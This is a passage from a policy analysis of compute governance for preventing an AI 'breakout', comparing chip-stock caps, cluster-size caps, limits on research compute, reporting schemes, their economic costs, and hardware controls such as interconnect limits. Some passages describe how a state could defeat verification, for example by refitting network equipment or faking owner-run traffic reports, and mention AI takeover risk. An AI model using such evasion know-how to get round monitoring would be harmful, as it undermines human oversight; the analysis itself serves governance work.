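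Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about how much methods will improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the reader's tenfold allowance would last about two years. In less than six years, methods would be 500 times as efficient, and 16 chips could match the largest known run with two years of training. The reader's estimate of 50 years therefore holds only if progress almost stops. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training and faster chips to try to bring this about.

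Without the research ban, the registration threshold would fail quickly. To give the same protection, it would have to drop from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Under the draft's timetable, inspectors would need two years just to find all the 16-chip clusters.

The choice between 16 and 64 chips matters mostly for small hidden projects. A government planning a breakout would use the millions of chips in registered data centres. The MIRI researchers acknowledge the worry that these chips could make breakout time too short, and rely on strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

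### What a limit on cluster size would add

The MIRI draft sets no maximum size for a registered cluster. It would make clusters larger, because owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to bigger monitored sites, where they could keep using them remotely. Sites with more than 10,000 could usually stay where they are. Fewer sites are easier for rivals to watch and, if necessary, disable, which shortens response time. But having fewer sites also makes it easier for a government to combine the chips for a breakout.

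A real size cap would do the reverse. If no site could hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the worked example's run would take almost eight years at one site, so a state in a hurry would have to build a bigger one. Finke reports that the fastest build of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. The table replaces the example's 60 days of conversion with these building times.

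| H100-equivalents diverted | Breakout with no cluster cap | With a cap, if building takes 4 months | With a cap, if building takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 349 days | 409 days | 654 days |
| 10 million | 89 days | 149 days | 394 days |
| 100 million | 63 days | 123 days | 368 days |

A cap on cluster size adds the same number of days however many chips there are, so it still helps when the stock is too large for a stock cap to make much difference. Rivals could also see data centre construction from above, so most of the added time would be warning time. Building for ten million chips would probably take more than four months, since they would fill about seven data centres the size of Colossus 2. But a state could put up the buildings and power lines beforehand and say they were for something else, so the cap would have to cover empty buildings with very large power connections.

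The cap should also count all the chips at a site as one cluster, however they are connected, as the MIRI draft does. A cap that only forbade fast links would be much weaker, because adding cables to an existing building takes far less time than constructing a new one.

The state could avoid construction by spreading the run over its existing sites. If this halved the chips' efficiency, ten million chips would need 58 days instead of 29, and the breakout would take 118 days. The cap would then add only 29 days to the breakout.

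A cluster cap does even less against automated research. Each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips, and the copies can exchange results as text over ordinary connections. A state could run millions of copies at sites that all complied with the cap. It would still need some larger runs to turn the results into a better model, but it could do much of the research first without moving any chips.

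### How the two caps compare

| | Stock cap | Cluster cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it lengthens | Run time, for both training and automated research | Conversion time, or run time if the state spreads training over many sites |
| What it leaves untouched | Conversion time | Automated research on many small clusters |
| When it helps most | When the stock is small for the size of the project | When the project needs one very large training run |
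| Effect of threefold yearly gains in efficiency | Run time falls by two thirds every year | Little change until one permitted cluster is enough, after which the cap adds almost nothing |

Better methods steadily weaken the stock cap, while the cluster cap lasts longer but then fails within about a year. A breakout at an existing site of 100,000 chips, including 60 days to take it over, would take 381 days after two years of progress and 167 days after three, so building a larger site in four months would still be faster. After four years, the breakout would take 96 days, and the state would have no reason to build a larger site. If methods improved tenfold a year, the state would reach that point in less than two years.

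A stock cap might also slow the search for better methods, as it would in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. A cluster cap would probably slow it less, because companies could keep buying chips and use them for thousands of smaller experiments.

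## Would limits on how compute is used preserve warning time?

Stock and cluster caps limit the hardware itself, but a government could instead limit how the hardware is used. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting how fast any AI system may run, which would hold inference down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting research and letting companies use the freed chips to serve customers, which would increase inference. Neither proposal would reduce N, the number of chips a state could divert. They could preserve warning time only by slowing the fall in C, the amount of calculation left to do, or by making a breakout easier to notice.

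### Aguirre's limit on inference speed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes two worldwide limits on compute to prevent superintelligence. The first caps the total compute used to produce any AI output, including the model's training, at 10^27 FLOP. The second caps the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre would enforce both by law, supported by controls in the chips.

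Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, so the speed limit is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has about fifteen times as many. Aguirre also equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would make a B200 ten times as fast as an H100. A B200 is only a little more than twice as fast on 16-bit numbers, so this figure probably assumes a less precise number format. By that count, 10,000 B200s would reach the limit, though they equal only about 23,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers. A treaty would have to specify the number format, as the MIRI draft does.

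The limit applies to each system, so its effect depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) trace an output back through every calculation that could have changed it, including the outputs of other models, and stop where a person has significantly changed the input. Copies of a model that answer different customers do not affect each other's answers, so each would count separately. Each would use a tiny fraction of the limit, and a company could run as many as its chips allowed. Copies that pass research results to one another would count as one system, at least if no person reworked the results in between. The limit would therefore constrain fully autonomous research, where Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line, much more than it would constrain a service with many customers.

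Even so, a single research system could be very large. If a model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word fragment it writes, and the chips achieve 10 percent of their top speed, a system at the limit would write 50 million fragments a second. That is enough for a million copies writing 50 fragments a second each. These numbers are illustrative, but a limit that allows close to a million AI researchers in one programme probably wouldn't slow an intelligence recursion much. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run 17 such programmes at once.

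A limit on a company's total inference would avoid this problem, but the company could then use the remaining chips for training. If a regulator limited training as well, some chips would sit idle, and companies would stop buying chips they could not use. In the long run, the two limits would amount to a cap on the stock of chips.

Better methods weaken Aguirre's limits too. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved as quickly. The training limit was larger than any existing run when Aguirre proposed it. Grok 4's training compute reached half the limit in 2025, and commercial developers have probably passed it since. *Close the Gates* (2023), an earlier version of the essay, accepts that systems within its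 limits would still be very disruptive.

### Dean and Larsen's limit on research

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published a proposal with the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Under it, companies would first report how they divide their compute, then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable.

To prepare the reports, a company would log every job it runs, measured in hours of chip time. The log would record who started the job, the type of chip, the time, and the model, code or data involved. For inference, it would also record whether the results are used in training. The company would then convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the jobs, using AI and human reviewers. Work counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer.

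The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would give the shares, the method, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. A third-party auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. They want companies to move the reports as soon as possible to a channel with real liability for false reports, such as financial disclosures.

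They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. If this means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities work might really be using 21 percent. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is also fairly optimistic, and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or soon.

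Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an example company:

| Use of compute | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows are both capabilities work, and their combined share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. They propose a stricter cap of 15 percent. They roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI does the research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable regime such as Plan A. They published quickly, and say they are not very confident in any detail.

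In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested an even stricter version. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. The project warned that most of the time gained from a constant share would come while models are still relatively weak. This is a serious drawback, because a deterrence regime most needs extra time when a state is close to superintelligence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would instead shift compute only after automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk. This would avoid slowing research too early, but everyone would have to recognise in time that the threshold had been crossed.

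Taking compute from customers for safety research could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it would not slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can get extra compute for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. If full-speed development has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on lowers this to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. AI still reaches each level of capability on the same date, so a government that worries mainly about accidents could accept this approach, but one that wants more time to react to a rival could not.

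A limit on shares also allows more compute over time, because the total keeps growing. If a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, 20 percent of it after 15 months will equal 66 percent of the starting total. With a 15 percent cap, reaching that amount takes about 19 months. To keep the absolute amount constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share.

The steps that AI companies announced on 30 November 2026 don't limit chip stocks either, so companies could follow them all and still buy as many chips as they could afford. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues.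 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation, none of which is a limit on chips: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

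### What happens if a company drops the limit

In Dean and Larsen's example, raising the capabilities share from 20 percent back to 66 percent multiplies capabilities compute by 3.3. The company already owns and runs the chips, and it employs people who know how to use them for research. Switching the chips to automated research would take hardly any time, but switching them to one very large training run would take some time because the chips that serve customers may be spread over many sites.

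It is less clear how much faster the research would go. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stays the same, 3.3 times the compute makes progress 1.7 times as fast. But AI now does much of the labour, and the company could use some of the extra chips to run more AI. If labour also grew 3.3-fold, progress would be 3.3 times as fast. The table applies the formula to the three limits, assuming the company returns to 66 percent.

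| Share allowed for capabilities work | Increase in capabilities compute | Speed-up with the same labour | Speed-up if labour grows as much as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 15% | 4.4 times | 1.9 times | 4.4 times |
| 5% | 13 times | 3.2 times | 13 times |

A stricter limit slows research more while companies obey it, but makes the jump in research speed larger when they stop. Forethought's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A applies here too, because companies could move compute from customer service to research. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's research that others have attributed to AI, and that this favours rules that restrict research compute. The exponents in the formula are uncertain, but Tadepalli says the argument about Anthropic doesn't depend on this particular formula.

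The five best-supplied laboratories used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The worked example's run of 10^28 FLOP would take 241 days on 20 percent of them, 73 days on 66 percent, and 48 days on all of them. The limit therefore makes the run much slower for laboratories that comply, but does not slow a laboratory or government that decides to break it.

A limit on research does have one lasting effect, because nobody can instantly recover the research that companies did not do. If the limit slows algorithmic progress, C stays higher, so even a state that uses every chip has more calculation to do. By Greenblatt's formula, a 15 percent cap would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labour stayed the same. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would then become a 1.7-fold gain. The table shows run time after two years for a state that starts with one million chips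 and a 289-day run, and diverts its whole stock when it breaks out.

| | Stock grows 2.6-fold a year | Stock does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on research | 5 days | 32 days |
| 15 percent cap on research | 14 days | 96 days |

The cap on research makes the run about three times as long in both columns. If the stock grows, this adds only about nine days, which would rarely be enough to change what a rival could do. If the stock is frozen, it adds about two months. So a limit on research seems much more useful as an addition to a stock cap than as a replacement for one. The combination would cost companies more, though, since they could no longer make up for lost research by serving many more customers with new chips.

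The benefit also depends on slowing research itself. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a rule delays only training runs, better methods pile up unused in a "software overhang". The next large run could then use them all at once, or a rival could steal them first. This is close to the worst case for a deterrence regime, because C would keep falling while the models everyone could see stayed the same.

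Another way to limit use is to keep the newest models out of AI research for some months after training. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider this delay about as good as a cap on research compute, or slightly worse, and would ideally combine the two. They expect the cap to slow research immediately and the delay to help more in the long term. But a laboratory could end the delay even faster than it could move its chips to research, because the newest model would already exist.

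### Would outsiders notice in time?

If the example company abandoned the limit and returned to its old shares, its customers would lose more than 60 percent of the compute that serves them. Many would notice within hours, but they wouldn't know why, because a technical failure or preparations for a new product might look similar. If the company took the compute from safety research instead, customers would notice nothing, and the first warning would have to come from auditors or employees.

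The reports could show what had happened only after a delay. Suppose each report covers two weeks and takes another week to prepare and audit. A change at the start of a reporting period would then become public after three weeks. If the laboratories used 66 percent of their compute for the 73-day run, rivals would have 52 days left to respond. If they used all of it, the run would finish sooner and rivals would have 27 days, slightly less than the four weeks that the Bipartisan Policy Center considered too short to stop an Iranian breakout.

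These margins would shrink quickly. After one more year of 2.6-fold growth, the 73-day run would take 28 days, and a report after three weeks would leave rivals one week. Biweekly reports might be good enough for the laboratories' chip stock of late 2025, but not for long, and certainly not if rivals need several attempts at sabotage. Aguirre's plan starts with quarterly estimates of compute use, which would be too slow even now. With ten million chips, the entire 89-day breakout in the worked example could fit between two estimates.

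Faster reporting looks feasible, since companies would log jobs as they ran them. An auditor with direct access to the logs could compare the totals with the limit every day and leave the harder task of classifying unusual projects for the full report. This could recover most of the three weeks if the auditor also had a duty to alert rival governments. Dean and Larsen's proposal has no such duty, because they designed the reports to build trust among companies and the public. China might not trust an auditor working under American law, and the United States would have at least as much reason to doubt a Chinese one. A government that ordered a breakout could also stop the reports, although a missing report would be a strong warning.

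Reports from the leading laboratories would also leave out more than half of the world's chips. Lifland points out that auditors have to check both that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that nobody is using compute they can't see. The chip registries in the MIRI draft and Plan A would help with the second check, so limits on use would need much of the same inspection system as a stock cap.

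If a country's laboratories published every two weeks how much compute served customers, anyone, including a rival, could also use the reports to work out how much they could switch to research at short notice. Daley expects governments to hold back this kind of information about mobilisation, and it would become more sensitive as more compute went to serving customers.

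## What would a cap cost while demand for AI grows fast?

Under a limit on research, companies could serve new customers with the chips that researchers gave up, but a cap on the whole chip stock would eventually force new customers to take compute from other customers. The cost of the cap is the value of what people would have done with the chips it kept from being added.

No published study appears to have estimated the cost of a cap while demand for AI grows fast. Gan's model of safety research uses a suitable measure, a budget for the services that customers may lose over time. But the laboratory's compute keeps growing in the model, so it doesn't estimate the cost of a cap.

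### How fast is demand growing?

Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025. Its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. The company reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. At the May rate, customers were paying about $11 billion a quarter, nearly twice what the company spent on all its compute in the second quarter, including compute for research.

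A company can grow by taking customers from its competitors, so the market as a whole has probably grown more slowly. It still has a lot of room to grow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that American consumers and firms are quickly taking up AI, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Revenue is a better guide to demand than the number of tokens (word fragments) that models process, because a large model does far more calculation per token than a small one.

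The price per token falls by about 98 percent a year, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Yet Epoch AI reports that the hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Cheaper tokens have evidently not reduced demand for chips, probably because customers use many more tokens and switch to larger models.

Some buyers can't get the chips they want even at the higher rent, and a cap would make this shortage worse. Most of the newer cloud companies prefer to rent out large clusters for five years, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan*. AI startups that want shorter contracts have to pay more in advance, rent fewer chips than they need or wait a long time. Companies that run models for others would rather go without than commit for more than a year.

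### How a cap would ration compute

Suppose that the amount of AI service people would buy at today's price grows fourfold a year. Better methods let each chip deliver twice as much service every year, and a treaty lets the chip stock grow 1.5-fold. The supply of service then grows threefold a year, so after t years

share of demand met at the old price = (2 × 1.5 / 4)^t = 0.75^t

At the old price, supply would meet 75 percent of demand after one year and 42 percent after three. In practice the price would rise until demand fell to match supply. The size of the increase depends on how strongly customers react to it. If each 1 percent increase in price reduces demand by e percent, the price after t years would be (4/3)^(t/e) times the old one.

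| Years under the cap | Share of demand met at the old price | Price if e = 0.5 | Price if e = 1 | Price if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 56% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 42% | 5.6 times | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |

The people willing to pay least would stop buying. A bank would keep using AI to check its code, while someone who makes funny videos might give up. So losing 58 percent of the use would mean losing less than 58 percent of the value, measured by what people would pay. That measure is crude, because an advertising company can outbid a rural clinic even though the clinic's use might do more good.

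Owners of existing chips would gain. If e is 1, the rent for a chip would rise 2.7-fold in the first year, because each chip would deliver twice as much service and each unit of service would sell for a third more. Most of the increase would go to large cloud companies, including from startups that own no chips and would have to pay the higher rent.

Comparing prices under the cap with the old price also understates the cap's cost, because prices would fall without it. If the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, the supply of service would grow 5.2-fold a year and outpace demand. After three years under the cap, customers would have 19 percent of the service they would have had without it.

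These figures assume that research keeps its share of the chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers get only 21 percent of a laboratory's compute. To keep the old price, the laboratory would have to double the chips serving customers every year. It could do this for three years by raising customers' share to half of its compute, and would still have twice as much for everything else as it had at the start. Customers would first run short of compute in the sixth year.

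That example is invented, and laboratories would be reluctant to let research lag because it produces their next models. Also, more than half of the world's chips are outside the leading laboratories, and many of those chips already serve customers. Even so, a cap would probably hurt customers less than the table suggests.

### Efficiency can soften the shortage and shorten a breakout

Better methods reduce the burden of a cap, but some also reduce C, the amount of computation a breakout takes. If a company stores its model's work on a long document instead of repeating it for each question, it can serve more customers with the same chips. This does little for a large training run. But a better way to choose training data helps the forbidden run as much as commercial ones.

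The table starts with a stock that could finish the worked example's run in 289 days, then applies three years of the example's growth in demand and efficiency.

| Yearly growth of the chip stock | Demand met at the old price | Run time if better methods also help training | Run time if they help only customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 36 days | 289 days |
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 11 days | 86 days |
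| Twofold | 100% | 5 days | 36 days |
| 2.6-fold | More than 100% | 2 days | 16 days |

A cap at twofold growth would cause no shortage at the old price, but it would preserve at most 20 days of warning time compared with recent growth. A freeze would preserve much more but leave seven eighths of demand unmet. If better methods help training as much as they help customer service, rivals would have only 36 days of warning even under a freeze.

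Methods that help customers without speeding up research would be ideal for a deterrence regime, but automated research makes the two harder to separate. Copies of a model that do research run on the same software as copies that answer customers, so software that lets a chip answer more customers also lets it run more copies doing research. After three years of 1.5-fold annual growth in chips, the 90-day research project in the earlier example would take 49 days. If the number of copies each chip could run also doubled every year, the project would take 17 days.

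### What less construction would do to the economy

Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide are spending almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former White House economist, puts American spending at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom.

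The construction boom has raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because about three quarters of the extra spending goes to imports. Higher share prices have also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6 percent, or $200 billion a year. Neither figure includes what people produce with AI, so neither measures the value of the services that would be lost under a cap.

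They are more useful for judging how large the shock would be if construction stopped. In the simulation, losing both the boom and the gains in share prices would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Furman doesn't consider this anything like a recession, though he stresses that the result comes from just one model.

A cap that allowed some growth would cut construction much less than a freeze would. At 1.5-fold growth, owners of 53 million H100-equivalents could add 26.5 million in the first year and replace up to 11 million old ones. Companies bought about 33 million in 2026, by the earlier estimate. Epoch AI finds that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending would fall 13 to 38 percent from its 2026 level. A freeze would allow only replacements and cut spending by three quarters or more.

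Under a cap, other industries could use some of the resources that data centres no longer needed. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while housing investment fell, partly because data centres crowded out home building. Furman adds that the boom pushes up interest rates, which discourages builders. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips have also become more expensive.

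The cost of a cap would also depend on how much notice the government gave. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), data centres could need investment worth 3.6 percent of American GDP a year through 2032, and owners increasingly borrow the money in ways that hide the risk. A sudden freeze could leave lenders with half-finished buildings that nobody is allowed to fill with chips. Announcing the cap a few years ahead would avoid some of these losses, but it would give owners a reason to stock up on chips before the deadline.

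### What slower AI would cost

The largest cost would probably be delayed or lost economic growth. Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points (Shenk 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). If a cap delayed that extra growth by one year, output would then stay below its uncapped path by roughly the percentage AI would have added in a year. Multiplying that percentage by American GDP, which Furman's figures imply is about $34 trillion, gives a rough cost for each year of delay.

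| What AI adds to yearly growth | Output lost per year after a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points, the lowest forecast | $34 billion |
| 2.6 percentage points, RAND's median | $870 billion |
| 30 percentage points, the highest forecast | $10 trillion |

The middle row comes from RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, which comes closest to estimating what would be lost under a cap. It compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can fully replace human workers, and finds that the second economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster (median 2.6). This is an upper bound because it assumes that fully autonomous AI is safe and successfully deployed.

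A cap would limit autonomous AI instead of ruling it out, so it should cost less than RAND's figures. But most of the differences in growth come from how many AI workers a given amount of compute can run and how much is invested in compute. A cap would directly restrict that investment, so it could become very expensive if it lasted until the 2040s.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year much more likely than 10 percent over the next 10 to 15 years. They think new abilities will take a long and unpredictable time to affect GDP. If so, the supply of chips may not be the main limit on the economy for some years, and a cap would cost less than the demand for compute suggests. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on productivity so far, which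 is consistent with a slow start.

In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. A cap would cost the most in a world like that. Rivals would also want one most, because AI that could transform an economy so quickly would give them the most reason to fear a breakout.

### Plan A's abundance and its critics

*Introducing Plan A* argues that people would hardly notice what they gave up. Under the plan, the economy would still grow at double-digit and even triple-digit rates, and a cure for cancer would arrive by 2035. People would give up an even faster and more dangerous transformation. The essay concedes that its case fails if AI is on course to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

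This argument offers little support for a cap meant to preserve warning time, because much of Plan A's abundance comes from the fast compute growth it allows. A state that wanted long breakout times could not promise the same abundance.

Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, rejects the plan's economics. He doubts that GDP will grow by 50 percent in 2032, because firms must first make robots reliable, get legal permission to use them and reorganise their work around them. He also objects that the limits create "state-administered scarcity rents", which supposedly pay each American about $1 million a year. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that he ignores its detailed arguments for fast growth and that the plan would greatly reduce AI companies' profits.

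Krier is right that a binding cap creates scarcity rents, but they would arise even if the government gave the permits away. The companies that received the permits would then keep the money, while an auction would move some of it to the public. His doubts about the size of the payments are harder to dismiss.

By a rough calculation, a permit auction might raise about $170 billion in the United States in its first year, or $500 per person. Spending of $1 trillion on 33 million H100-equivalents comes to about $30,000 each, including the data centre. If scarcity made each one worth 30 percent more, a permit would sell for up to $9,000. The cap would allow 26.5 million H100-equivalents in its first year, and about 19 million of them would go to the United States at its current share.

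Plan A's first dividend, $25,000 per person in 2033, is fifty times as much, which is plausible only if AI has already transformed the economy. The owners of the 38 million H100-equivalents already in the United States would gain about $340 billion, twice what the auction raised, unless the government charged for existing chips too. Plan A would also auction permits for robots, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Those permits could raise far more if robots did much of the work.

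The money would compensate people for higher prices, but it wouldn't bring back the lost services. The revenue could also tempt a government to loosen the cap. If e is above 1, selling more permits raises more revenue as well as allowing more AI.

### Exempting medicine and science

A government might exempt hospitals and researchers from the cap to protect them from the shortage, but their chips would still be available for a breakout. Suppose hospitals and researchers start with 5 percent of all chips and double their stock every year, while everyone else's stock grows 50 percent a year. After three years, hospitals and researchers would hold 11 percent of all chips.

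It would be safer to reserve part of the permitted stock for medical and scientific work. In the shortage example, guaranteeing the old price to 5 percent of demand would lower the share of demand that everyone else could meet after three years from 42 percent to 39 percent. That is a small reduction, but a large gap between the guaranteed price and the market price would encourage companies to describe ordinary work as medical or scientific. If the protected share grew to 20 percent, others could meet only 28 percent of their demand.

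Vouchers funded by the auction revenue might work better. A hospital with a voucher would still pay the full price for each hour of compute, so it would have a reason not to waste any. The government would have to decide which buyers deserved vouchers, but not which chips were medical.

### Would growth slow without a cap?

If chips become scarce anyway, a cap would cost less and add less warning time. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 forecast, projects that yearly growth in AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, and manufacturers of other chips will use some of them. Memory and packaging could also hold production back.

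If annual growth fell evenly from 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold in 2031, it would drop below 1.5-fold in 2030. A 1.5-fold cap that began in 2027 would therefore slow growth for only three years. At the end of 2029, the capped stock would be 57 percent of the uncapped one, compared with 19 percent if growth continued at 2.6-fold. With unchanged methods, the 289-day run would take 86 days under the cap and 48 without it. The cap would preserve 38 days, compared with 70 under 2.6-fold growth, but at a much lower cost to customers.

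A shortage of money may also slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. It expects compute growth at the leading laboratories to slow within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. But a laboratory close to superintelligence might speed up the economy that much, so rivals could not count on a lack of money to slow a breakout.

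Local opposition is less reliable than either for slowing growth, because developers can move to other states or abroad. China may not face the same opposition, so a slowdown in American towns could shift the balance between the two countries without giving either any assurance about the other.

A shortage of electricity or building sites could also leave chips waiting in warehouses. Companies wouldn't keep buying chips for years if they couldn't switch them on, but a government in a hurry could cut off other users of electricity and run the stored chips. Customers would go without all the computing those chips could provide, while rivals would gain less warning time than they would expect from counting only the running chips.

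## Can hardware controls slow conversion so that scale need not be capped?

Capping the chip stock lengthens only the run time and leaves customers short of compute. A government could instead let the stock grow and make civilian chips slower to convert. In the worked example, a breakout on ten million H100-equivalents takes 60 days of conversion and 29 days of run time. Halving the stock would add 29 days, while raising conversion time to 180 days would add 120.

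| H100-equivalents diverted | Breakout time | With half the chips | With 180 days of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 349 days | 639 days | 469 days |
| 10 million | 89 days | 118 days | 209 days |
| 100 million | 63 days | 66 days | 183 days |

Slower conversion adds more time in every row but the first, and better methods do not reduce that gain. If C fell threefold a year for two years, ten million chips would finish the run in 3 days and five million in 6, but conversion would still take 180 days. The 180-day figure is only an illustration. Researchers have estimated how long hardware controls would take to develop, but they have rarely estimated how long a government would take to undo them.

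### Slow links between groups of chips

When thousands of chips train one model, each group processes its own share of the data and then swaps gradients (corrections to the model's numbers) with the other groups. Copies of a finished model don't need to do this because they only take in questions and send out answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

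Scher and Thiergart base their proposed bandwidth limit on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. During training, each pod of 128 H100s had to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that serves customers needs about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less. Some training methods need much less communication, and Scher and Thiergart assume that these could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes per second. Their limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still make such training about 100 times slower.

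At that speed the example's 29-day run would take almost eight years, so a state would remove the limit first. To do that, it would have to replace the network equipment around 78,000 pods. If one crew could refit a pod in a day, a thousand crews would need 78 days. A government that had trained more crews and stored the equipment beforehand could finish much sooner. Scher and Thiergart concede that a country leaving an agreement could easily undo the limits. But cameras in the data centres would show the first crew at work, so rivals would get warning at the start of the conversion.

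Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested interconnect limits on four Nvidia A100 chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. A low-communication training method reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected it because it produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

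This is encouraging, but the test used only four chips, far fewer than a production data centre has, and Scher supervised the project, so it is not an independent check of his proposal. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, which is below the limit in the test but above the stricter one that Scher and Thiergart calculated, so image services might need separate chips with extra supervision. Inspectors would also have to allow short periods of fast traffic for loading models, perhaps every 48 hours, because Llama would take 75 days to load at 125 kilobytes per second.

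The software for the test would take engineers a couple of weeks to install and needs no new hardware. But it runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the owner could trivially fake the reports. A version that a rival could trust needs separate equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits traffic with dedicated network processors.

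### Chips with fixed partners

The idea of limiting links between chips goes back to a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, which described a "fixed set", a small group of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but not with chips outside the group. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre describes a version in which each chip holds a list of permitted partners and can connect only to those.

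To combine such chips, a state would have to defeat the lock in every chip or replace the chips, because new cables would not help. As long as the lock held, this could delay conversion much longer than slow links between pods would. However, a flaw in the design would probably affect every chip of the same model, so the added delay could disappear all at once. The lock would also inconvenience owners, who could not freely regroup their chips when some broke down or when a new AI model needed a larger group.

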